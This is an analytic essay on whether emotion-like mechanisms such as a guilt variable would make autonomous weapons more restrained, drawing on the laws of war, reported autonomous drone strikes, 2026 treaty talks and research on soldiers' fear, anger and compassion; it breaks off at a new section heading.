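# Do emotion-like mechanisms make autonomous weapons more or less restrained?

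## What is the question, and what would count as restraint?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the 2000s, engineers, soldiers and lawyers have argued over whether such a machine could obey the laws of war, the treaties and customs that limit how armies fight. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots could behave better than soldiers because they have no fear or anger to cloud their judgment. Yet he and Patrick Ulam also designed software that gives an armed robot a guilt variable, a number that rises after the robot does unexpected harm and progressively disables its weapons.

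The two ideas fit together because they concern different emotions. Arkin wants to leave out fear and anger, which can drive soldiers to shoot people they should not, and to include a stand-in for guilt, which can keep people from repeating a wrong. Cruder arguments for military robots miss this difference. *Warfare*, a 2026 reference entry on autonomous weapons, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command praising them in 2005: "They don't care if the guy next to them has just been shot." Such a machine will not avenge a fellow soldier, but it will not pity anyone either, and how much that matters depends on what pity does for soldiers.

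Four groups of emotions come up in the dispute. Fear is a response to danger, and it can make a soldier shoot too early or hide and not shoot at all. Anger is a response to a loss or an insult. When it becomes a wish for revenge, the victim may be a prisoner or a villager who had no part in the original harm. Guilt and shame are both about one's own conduct, but guilt is about the act and shame is about the kind of person one appears to be. Expecting to feel either one can make someone hold back. Compassion is a response to another's suffering, whether or not anyone did wrong. Guilt, shame and compassion are called moral emotions because they are tied to right and wrong or to others' welfare, but they don't always restrain people. A soldier ashamed of looking weak in front of the squad may fire because of that shame.

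An emotion-like mechanism is an internal variable or state that guides behaviour in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not the machine feels anything. Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable is one example. In a person, guilt combines an unpleasant feeling, the thought of having done wrong, attention that keeps returning to the act, and less readiness to do it again. An engineer can copy that reduced readiness in a machine without copying the feeling.

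The same reasoning applies to the emotions that nobody wants in a weapon. Once a sentry gun is damaged, its software could require less evidence before firing. Under attack, the gun would then shoot more readily, as a frightened soldier might, without feeling fear. Knowing that a weapon feels nothing is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave, because that depends on what its software does.

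### The rules a weapon would have to keep

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, cover new weapons as well as old ones. Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stressed this to Gault (2026) in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*. Four rules matter most for this subject.

**Distinction** means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. If one man on a roof is setting up a mortar and another is mending a satellite dish, a machine-gunner across the street may aim only at the man with the mortar. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one.

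**Proportionality** requires that expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A pilot may bomb an ammunition truck on an empty road. If the same truck is beside a crowded market, the attack may well be unlawful, even though the truck is still a military target. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, and the rule sets no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

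**Precautions in attack** are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. For example, if a drone crew is following what looks like a troop lorry and sees children climb down from the back, it has to call off the strike. Verification is hard for autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that a drone's software is trained to recognise a category of target but not the specific object it will hit. If jamming then cuts the radio link, no person can check the target.

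The last rule protects people who are **hors de combat**, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. The protection lasts as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Suppose a rifleman jumps into a trench and finds an enemy soldier unconscious beside a loaded gun. He may not kill the soldier, although he could lawfully have done so a minute earlier. Anger makes this rule especially hard to follow, because the soldier was trying to kill him moments before. The rule is also hard for a machine to apply, since a wounded man on the ground can look much like a man lying down to aim.

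Besides the law, soldiers follow rules of engagement, which are their own military's orders on when and how they may use force. These orders are often stricter than the law.

### Compliance and restraint

A sniper has an enemy army cook in the scope. The cook wears a uniform, carries a bucket of water and has not surrendered. On the usual reading of the law, he is a legitimate target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, even if he poses no danger at that moment. Some lawyers argue that soldiers must capture instead of kill where they can do so without added risk, but many military lawyers reject this. The sniper watches for a while and does not shoot.

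Compliance means obeying the laws of war. Restraint means using less force than one could, which includes compliance but also includes sparing people whom the law allows one to kill. The sniper showed restraint by sparing the cook, though shooting the cook would also have been legal. A lower rate of war crimes shows better compliance, but it doesn't show whether a machine spares people like the cook, because a machine could obey the law perfectly and still kill every lawful target it found.

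More restraint is not always better, either. If a guard holds fire while a gunman walks up to a crowded shelter, the guard has shown restraint, but people die as a result. A gun with a broken firing pin would count as perfectly restrained if restraint only meant not firing. To judge a mechanism that reduces firing, we need to know which shots it prevents.

Whether a weapon is more restrained also depends on what it is compared with. The relevant cases are a human soldier, a machine with only rules, and a machine with the same rules plus an emotion-like mechanism. A machine with only rules would need only Arkin's ethical governor, a software check that blocks a proposed attack if it breaks a coded rule. The claim that a weapon is safer because it cannot panic compares such a machine with a human soldier. The claim that a guilt variable adds restraint needs a different test, in which the same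 machine runs with and without the variable. These comparisons are easy to confuse, since a robot with a guilt variable might behave far better than a terrified soldier, but all of the improvement could come from its rules.

Rules alone can also make a weapon more restrained than the law requires. A programmer could forbid a weapon to fire on anyone who is not visibly armed, which would spare the cook without anything resembling compassion in the software. An emotion-like mechanism therefore has to do something better than a stricter rule would. The mechanism is also made of coded rules, but it has an internal state that changes with events and carries over into later choices. It could plausibly improve on a stricter rule in situations that the rule-writers did not foresee, or by applying lessons from the weapon's own past attacks.

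### What autonomous weapons have done by late 2026

*Warfare* sorts weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon does nothing until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine does some of the work while a person supervises and can step in. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Autonomous weapons in this last sense are not new. *Warfare* includes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, defensive systems that react faster than any supervisor could. But they fire mainly at incoming missiles and rockets, and the record of machines that find and attack people is short and patchy.

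A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that the panel's report left it unclear whether those drones had killed anyone.

In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test two years earlier in which Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode", with no video feed and no connection to a pilot. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The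 account depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Ukraine officially fields no weapon of this kind, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

The evidence for a third case includes wreckage that specialists examined. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on an investigation by The New York Times. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop. How much the drone chose is debatable. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, its operators had programmed it to destroy the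 station's propane tanks. It flew there with no link to its operators, failed to clear a building and blew up near people who were sheltering. Humans had chosen the place and the kind of object to hit, and had left the rest of the attack to the software.

On that account, the three people died because a drone hit the wrong thing, not because it panicked or sought revenge. It is also hard to see how guilt would have helped, unless the drone's software passed the lesson on to other drones, because a drone that destroys itself in its first attack cannot make a second.

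These cases do not amount to general use. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describe use in "select instances", with no widespread rollout so far. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) goes further and describes humans as still in control for now, which is hard to reconcile with the reports from Ukraine.

These reports contain no evidence of an emotion-like mechanism in any weapon that has been used. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. Kokhanovskyy summarized the Ukrainian drones as "Everything it sees will be killed", which makes a variable that might hold one back seem unlikely. The reports are weak evidence about weapons in general, because armed forces rarely publish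 their targeting code. The guilt variable comes from university research.

### The treaty talks

The Zaporizhzhia deaths intensified an old dispute about AI weapons that operate with no human involved. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish-language version of the New York Times report, reports that the ICRC vehemently opposes these weapons, while some experts think they are safer.

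Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide whether to make it binding only after the drafting is finished.

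Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the draft's wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

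Existing law therefore remains the standard. Under it, a guilt variable would not excuse an unlawful strike, and a strike could be lawful without one. Better behaviour would not be enough for the ICRC, which wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Someone who shares that view could accept that a guilt variable makes a weapon more restrained and still oppose letting the weapon choose whom to kill.

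## Do fear and anger make soldiers break the laws of war?

Fear can make soldiers misjudge a threat, and anger can make them want to hurt people they know are harmless. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint might fire on a car speeding towards him because he takes the driver for a suicide bomber, when the driver has only missed the stop sign. A patrol that lost a man to a roadside bomb that morning might drag a shopkeeper into the street and beat him, though nobody in the patrol thinks he planted the bomb.

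Fear mostly causes harm by making soldiers misjudge threats, and anger mostly by making them want to hurt people, though anger may also make them too quick to see an enemy. A soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian for an attacker has usually committed no war crime, but beating a harmless civilian is unlawful whatever the motive. Surveys of soldiers in Iraq mostly cover deliberate mistreatment, while the experiments mostly cover misjudged threats, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

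### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq answered an anonymous US Army survey. The Army had run mental-health surveys there since 2003, but this was the first with questions about battlefield ethics. The results appear in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, 2006).

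About 10% of the troops reported mistreating non-combatants. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) defines this as needlessly damaging Iraqis' property or needlessly hitting or kicking someone. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) also counts stealing. The 10% figure looks too low for the soldiers on either definition. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives a later breakdown of the same survey, in which 13% of soldiers admitted needless property damage alone and 6% admitted hitting or kicking a non-combatant.

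The team also asked how civilians should be treated. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In each group, 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, according to figures published by the advocacy group Human Rights First. Among soldiers, 41% found torture acceptable to save a comrade's life, as did 44% of Marines. Fewer than half of each group said they would report a fellow service member for unethical behaviour.

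Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants as soldiers with low levels. The ratio was about the same for soldiers who had seen heavy combat and for those who screened positive for a mental-health problem. Asked about the answers on torture, Gale Pollock, then the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that for troops who had watched friends get hurt, "having that thought is normal". In the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, she credited good leadership with keeping troops from acting on such thoughts. That may be true of torture, but some troops probably did act on their anger in smaller ways, given the 6% who hit or kicked someone.

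Anger may explain why the rate of misconduct was nearly double among angry soldiers, but combat could also have caused both the anger and the misconduct. Soldiers who fight a lot have more to be angry about, and they also search more houses and meet more civilians, so they have more chances to mistreat someone. Angry soldiers may also be more willing to admit misconduct.

The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008) surveyed 2,195 soldiers in Iraq in the autumn of 2007. To compare the years fairly, it estimated rates for a junior enlisted man nine months into his tour. An estimated 13.6% of such soldiers admitted needless property damage in 2007, up from 10.9% in 2006, and 6.1% admitted hitting or kicking, up from 5.3%. Neither rise was statistically significant.

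This time the team checked whether time spent near civilians explained the link with mental health. Among soldiers who spent the same number of hours outside their base, 19.1% of those with symptoms of depression, anxiety or acute stress admitted damaging property needlessly, against 9.9% of the others. The figures for insulting or cursing civilians were 48.4% and 26.5%. So time near civilians does not explain the gap. But the comparison did not adjust for combat, so the gap might reflect what happened during those hours, such as whether soldiers were under sniper fire or on guard duty.

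Neither survey's ethics questions covered the gravest acts. They included kicking a civilian but not killing one. *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury* puts the share of US combat infantry from Iraq and Afghanistan who reported killing non-combatants at approximately 10% to 30%. That range can include accidents and lawful attacks in which civilians died, so it does not measure war crimes.

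### The Lancet training study

After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general commanding the Multi-National Division–Center in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under him. A team led by the division's psychiatrist designed the training, and Warner and colleagues assessed it in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, an officer or sergeant showed a small group short film clips and led a discussion from a script. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows soldiers attacking villagers in a rage. Another, from *Black Hawk Down*, shows a soldier trying to work out whether a child is a combatant, so the course covered both wanting to hurt people and misjudging threats. Starting with senior leaders, each level of leadership taught the level below it until the whole brigade had taken part. Soldiers had complained about slide briefings, and the designers wanted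 them to hear from the people who gave them orders.

The brigade trained between December 2007 and January 2008, seven to eight months into a 15-month tour. The researchers took their "before" figures from 397 soldiers in the brigade who had answered the Army's 2007 survey three to four months into the tour. Three to four months after the training, they invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers to answer the same questions, and 421 agreed. Both surveys were anonymous, and each covered about three months of behaviour.

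| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreatment | 36.0% | 58.9% |
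| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The declines in hitting or kicking and in ignoring the rules of engagement were small enough to be due to chance. The number of soldiers who hit or kicked someone fell from 24 to 14, and a sample of this size cannot show much about behaviour that rare.

Warner and colleagues then looked for what predicted misconduct among the 421 soldiers surveyed after the training. They grouped needless property damage with hitting and kicking, and 28 soldiers had done at least one of these. Before adjustment, soldiers with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having done so. After the researchers accounted for combat exposure, depression, time outside the base and demographics, the odds ratio for PTSD was 1.00, meaning no difference. Combat exposure was the only clear predictor left. Each extra point on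 the combat exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 45, multiplied the odds by about 1.07, so ten points roughly doubled them.

Only eight of the 28 soldiers had PTSD, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Depression came close to significance, with an odds ratio of 2.88. But *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result for PTSD. On a scale where zero means no relationship, its coefficients were 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD.

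These findings do not rule out a role for emotion. A soldier can be terrified or furious for an afternoon without having PTSD, which can last for years. Warner and colleagues did not measure anger separately, but they connect the effect of combat with veterans' accounts of uncontrollable rage after losing a close team member. If combat leads to misconduct partly by making soldiers angry, the figure for combat exposure includes the effect of that anger.

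### How far to trust the fall

All of these numbers depend on soldiers reporting their own misconduct. The soldiers surveyed after the training had recently heard from their commanders that mistreating civilians was unacceptable, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about it. Soldiers also had to judge whether damage had been "necessary". A soldier who has discussed looting in training may apply that word more strictly and so report more misconduct, which would make the training look less effective than it was.

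In their defence, the researchers point out that the surveys were equally anonymous and that months had passed since the training. Soldiers also reported less mistreatment *by others*, which supports the researchers' conclusion because reporting what someone else did is less risky than confessing. Some doubt remains, because soldiers protect their friends too.

The lack of a control group is the bigger problem. Nobody surveyed a similar brigade without the training, so anything else that changed between the two surveys could have caused the drop. Warner and colleagues answer that time in Iraq normally made conduct worse, which would make an improvement more striking. But in the 2007 Army survey, reported misconduct rose for roughly the first nine or ten months of a tour and then declined, and combat experience did not explain the decline. The second Lancet survey was taken at about months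 ten to twelve, when conduct may have been improving anyway. A late decline probably could not explain the whole drop to 5.0%, though, because on measures that followed this pattern, soldiers were generally still worse off at the end of a tour than at the start.

Another doubt is that the later months of the deployment may have been quieter. The researchers asked soldiers how often they had faced various dangers during the deployment. Before the training, 50% had been attacked or ambushed, and many months later the figure was 51%. The share who had searched homes or buildings hardly changed either. Perhaps nearly all the soldiers who patrolled had these experiences early on. But the figures are also consistent with a quieter period in which soldiers had fewer reasons and chances to damage people's homes.

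The training probably did some good, because the declines are large and appear across several questions, and attitudes moved in the same direction. Without a comparison brigade, there is no way to tell how much of the drop from 13.6% to 5.0% the training caused.

### Fear and the decision to shoot

Fear could make a soldier shoot the wrong person in two ways. It could make him worse at telling a gun from a phone, or he could tell them apart just as well but fire on weaker evidence. Someone who normally shoots when 80% sure might shoot at 60% when frightened. Psychologists call this a shift in response bias, and it can be recognised by an increase in shots at both real attackers and harmless people.

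Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, tested this on 36 police officers. Suspects appeared suddenly on a life-size screen and either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. To make the officers anxious, the researchers switched on an air cannon that fired small plastic bullets at them. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary on the Tactical Science blog, the officers averaged about 15 years' service, and each completed 48 trials with the cannon on and 48 with it off.

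The officers shot about 12% of surrendering suspects with the cannon off and about 18% with it on, when they were anxious. The original paper reports that errors "almost doubled" to nearly 20%, but the increase was only about half.

Eye-tracking of 20 officers showed that anxiety hardly changed where they looked. Mistaken shots also came about a tenth of a second sooner than correct ones, so the officers who fired them had probably not waited to see a weapon. Many said afterwards that when the cannon was on, they often fired as soon as they glimpsed a suspect. These results suggest that anxiety lowered the officers' threshold for firing. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, officers fired earlier at an approaching suspect with an electrical knife than at one with a plastic knife, but their estimates of the suspect's distance stayed the same.

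Soldiers show some of the same pattern. Gamble, Vettel and colleagues (2018), in *Different profiles of decision making and physiology under varying levels of stress*, put active-duty infantry through a realistic shoot/no-shoot course under low and high stress. Under high stress the soldiers "shot at more targets, friend or foe", which the researchers attributed to self-preservation. A lower threshold for shooting would produce the same result. But the researchers described the soldiers' responses as adaptive, a sign of expert training that works without deliberate control and helps protect performance from stress.

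Not every experiment finds this shift towards shooting. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* found that threatening soldiers with electric shocks for errors in shoot/don't-shoot decisions changed how fast they decided and how confident they felt, but not their ability to tell targets apart or their bias towards shooting. This is weak evidence that soldiers resist the effects of fear, because the shocks raised their physical arousal without making them report feeling any worse. The threat of a shock for an error also encourages people to be careful, whereas people facing a cannon that shoots back have a reason to fire first.

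Fear also makes soldiers shoot less accurately. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites a 2014 experiment by Nicky Nibbeling and colleagues in which high anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%. A soldier firing at a lawful target in a crowded street may then hit a bystander without misjudging who the enemy is or wanting to hurt a civilian. Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions*, found that more anxious officers communicated worse and applied less proportionate force during arrests.

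The most dramatic result in Heller's account is also the hardest to attribute to fear. In 2002, Harris Lieberman and colleagues reported on two groups of troops in exercises that simulated combat. According to *The fog of war*, a later journal version, one group consisted of Army Ranger officers with an average of nine years' service. The other came from the Navy's SEAL programme. The exercises combined lack of sleep, extreme weather, hard physical work and verbal abuse. Vigilance, reaction time, reasoning and memory all got much worse, and the researchers judged the damage greater than that from alcohol intoxication or sedatives. A machine-gunner in that condition is more likely to fire on the wrong group of people. But the exercises imposed all these stresses at once, so nobody can tell how much of the harm came from fear rather than exhaustion.

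Exhaustion can make soldiers less restrained even without fear or anger. Heller cites one study in which 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake, and another in which 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Soldiers in the 2007 Army survey reported sleeping 5.6 hours a day.

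Laboratories cannot ethically reproduce the fear of death. The air cannon only stings, and the officers who faced it were calmer by temperament than the general population, so the effect could be much larger on a nervous recruit under mortar fire, or smaller on combat veterans, who are used to danger. Recent research hasn't settled this. BRAIC's *New publication about the negative effects of acute stress on decision-making* (2024) describes a literature review that found stress generally harmful to decisions, but the findings came from civilians and animals. *Performing when it matters*, a thesis from Utrecht, reports that working in high heat raised military participants' heart rates but not their stress hormones, and that most of their performance on combat-related tasks remained stable. In Laycock's doctoral research, people under threat responded more strongly to feedback, which helped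 or hurt them depending on the situation. Fear clearly can lower the threshold for firing, but how often it does so in war is much less certain.

### Anger and revenge

Few experiments provoke anger and then give people a chance to hurt someone, so most of the evidence on the wish to hurt comes from surveys and veterans' accounts.

Psychologists have found that anger from one situation carries over into the next, so that people blame someone who had nothing to do with the original injury. Heller cites this research along with findings that angry people ignore new information, rely on stereotypes and take more risks. A soldier who has just lost a friend could thus come to see a whole village as guilty, which would make him want to hurt people and make him worse at judging who is dangerous. *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?*, published in Public Health Post, reports that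 anger is a common response to traumatic events in combat, and that it can energise people and sometimes improve their performance. This may be one reason armies do not try to eliminate it through training.

Aggression was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the study by Wilk and colleagues. This supports the idea that the wish to hurt matters, but aggression is partly behaviour. Someone who shouts at and shoves comrades will probably do the same to civilians, and the correlation doesn't show what made him aggressive.

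The 2007 Army survey provides some indirect evidence about revenge. Soldiers insulted or cursed civilians more as their tours went on, and the survey team looked for combat experiences that could explain the increase. Nine experiences each accounted for it by themselves, including coming under ambush or sniper fire, handling human remains, and seeing dead or seriously injured Americans. Another was facing a threat and being unable to respond because of the rules of engagement, which suggests that rules meant to protect civilians can leave soldiers angry at them.

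Knowing someone who had been seriously injured or killed was not among the nine, though we might expect it to be if revenge for lost comrades were the main cause. But 72% of the soldiers reported that experience, so it did little to distinguish them, and cursing is much less serious than killing. Each soldier also filled in only one questionnaire, so we cannot tell from the survey whether misconduct came before or after a loss. To test for revenge properly, researchers would have to record a unit's casualties by date and compare its treatment of civilians in the days before and after.

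*Harming Civilians or Prisoners*, a chapter on US veterans, examines the circumstances in which the harm took place. Veterans who harmed prisoners seem usually to have done so after attacks on clearly identifiable enemy forces. This timing is consistent with revenge, but armies take most of their prisoners after a fight, so it would look similar without revenge. Much of the harm to civilians took place while US forces were clearing the population, as a matter of policy, from areas they considered enemy-controlled. The veterans who had done the harm had seen much more severe combat than the others but differed from them in few other ways.

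Soldiers can seriously harm civilians without being frightened or angry. A soldier may drive a family from its home because headquarters ordered the area cleared, and calmer soldiers might have carried out the policy just as thoroughly. Permission could also partly explain Wilk and colleagues' finding on witnessed atrocities, since a soldier who sees his unit abuse people may become angrier but may also learn that the unit allows it.

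### Can training improve soldiers' judgment?

Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because he thinks soldiers cannot get much better. On his reading of the evidence, almost nothing can remove bias from their judgment, especially during a fight. US Army research on techniques such as considering the opposite of a planned decision found that they take time, which soldiers in a firefight do not have. Telling people to suppress their emotions fails and can make the emotions stronger. Heller sees promise only in changing the situation in which people choose, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food first, and he argues that soldiers cannot do this in combat.

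In the Lancet study, soldiers in the middle of a combat tour reported better behaviour after a training session of about an hour. This result mostly concerns deliberate misconduct, such as smashing a family's television, rather than errors of judgment. The training seems to have changed what soldiers were willing to do and what they thought their leaders would tolerate. The question closest to judgment asked about ethical situations in which soldiers had not known how to respond. The share reporting such situations fell from 30.0% to 11.2%, which shows more confidence but not necessarily better decisions. The study therefore doesn't refute Heller's claim about judgment. It does refute the broader conclusion that soldiers' compliance cannot improve much, unless something other than the training caused the whole fall in misconduct.

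Other studies test judgment and skill under fear more directly, and their findings are less pessimistic than his. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 police officers shoot at an opponent who fired back with coloured soap cartridges. At first, anxiety made everyone less accurate. One group then practised under fire while a control group practised without it. Afterwards, anxiety no longer reduced the first group's accuracy. Unlike the Lancet study, this one had a control group, but it measured only whether officers hit their target, not whether they chose the right one.

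*Response inhibition and shooting performance under threat*, a student thesis, reports that a short course of exercises in stopping an action already under way reduced civilian casualties in a simulated shooting task. The task did not threaten participants, so we don't know whether the benefit would hold under fire. Gamble and colleagues' conclusion that expert training buffers stress also suggests that training can help, but Heller omits it when he cites the errors reported in their study. *Battlefield ethics training* describes the possible next step of putting ethical dilemmas into exhausting field exercises so that soldiers practise handling them under strain.

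Heller is also too quick to say that militaries cannot change the situations in which their soldiers make decisions. Militaries decide how long soldiers sleep, how long a tour lasts and how a checkpoint is laid out, even though they cannot control when an ambush comes. Barriers that force cars to slow down two hundred metres away would give the frightened soldier at the checkpoint more time to look before deciding.

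## When do guilt and compassion hold soldiers back, and is that lost with a machine?

A frightened soldier who might fire on a speeding car might also lower his rifle when he sees a child in the back seat. A machine without emotions would have neither reaction. Whether an army should give up the compassion to be rid of the fear depends on how often guilt or compassion prevents a shot that nothing else would have prevented. Orders, habit and the opinion of comrades also keep soldiers from shooting, and engineers can write some of the same limits into software.

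### The body's reluctance to do harm

Psychologists have two main explanations for why most people dislike hurting others: people pity the victim, or they come to dislike the act itself. A child who hits others and sees them cry learns to feel uneasy about hitting, and later feels uneasy even when nobody cries. The psychologist James Blair also proposed that a victim's distress triggers an innate human brake on violence. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* reports that among children aged four to seven, a victim's sad face generally ends an attack.

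Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, tested whether performing a violent act upsets people even when it does no harm. One group of volunteers pretended to hurt someone, for example by firing a replica handgun into a man's face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat or smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar movements for innocent purposes, such as slicing a cardboard loaf. The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels tighten under stress.

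As the volunteers thought about what was coming, the measure rose by an average of 75 units in people about to do pretend harm, 34 in the watchers and 29 in the third group. Everyone knew that nobody would get hurt. The watchers reported feeling about as bad as the people who did the pretend harm, so pity is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The reluctance did not stop many people, though. Only one of the 108 volunteers declined to do anything at all, although the acts were harmless and there was little reason to refuse. Cushman and colleagues also point out that an act that doesn't look or feel violent, such as pressing the button that releases a bomb, may not trigger the reluctance. If they are right, it protects someone facing a bayonet much better than someone being bombed from an aircraft.

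Being upset may not prevent real violence either. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) studied a dilemma in which killing one person saves many. People who faced it in virtual reality had faster heart rates than people who only judged it, yet they were more likely to choose to kill.

Experiments with money find a similar concern for others, but also that it can easily disappear. In an online task in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, people imagined earning more money in return for more electric shocks. They gave up the extra money on 46% of trials when a stranger would get the shocks, and on 37% when they would get the shocks themselves. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) found that this greater concern for strangers effectively vanished when people were trying to avoid losing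 money rather than to gain it. Giving shocks is very different from killing, but soldiers are usually trying to avoid a loss, such as the death of a friend.

### People with blunted emotions

If emotion restrains people, those who feel less of it should be more willing to do harm. Some evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps produce emotional responses. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that such damage may impair pity, shame and guilt, and that damage before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour.

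On most moral dilemmas these patients answer much as other people do. But when a dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands, they are more likely than others to choose to kill one person to save several, and they decide faster, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. In healthy people, a stronger skin-conductance response, a sign of emotional arousal, goes with less willingness to endorse the killing. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that the patients show no such response before endorsing it. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were more aroused than other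 people and less willing to harm one person to save others.

The results fit the idea that emotion holds people back, but they come from small groups. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the theory behind much of this research, notes that one key study tested six patients. The patients also only said what ought to happen and never had to act. Choosing to kill one person to save five is not cruelty, and commanders have to make a similar kind of judgment when they assess proportionality.

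The patients are also a poor model for a machine. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that these patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, which costs them money. The injury seems to weaken pity while leaving resentment intact or making it worse. A soldier with this injury would be dangerous, but an unfeeling weapon would lack resentment as well as pity.

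Research on psychopathy raises the same problem. Psychopathic offenders show little empathy or remorse, and as a group they commit more violence than other offenders. But the standard checklist for psychopathy also counts impulsiveness and past antisocial behaviour, which generally predict violence better than the items about coldness. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know what is wrong but do not care. A lack of compassion is probably most dangerous in someone who also wants to hurt people or can't control himself.

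### Do people prone to guilt behave better?

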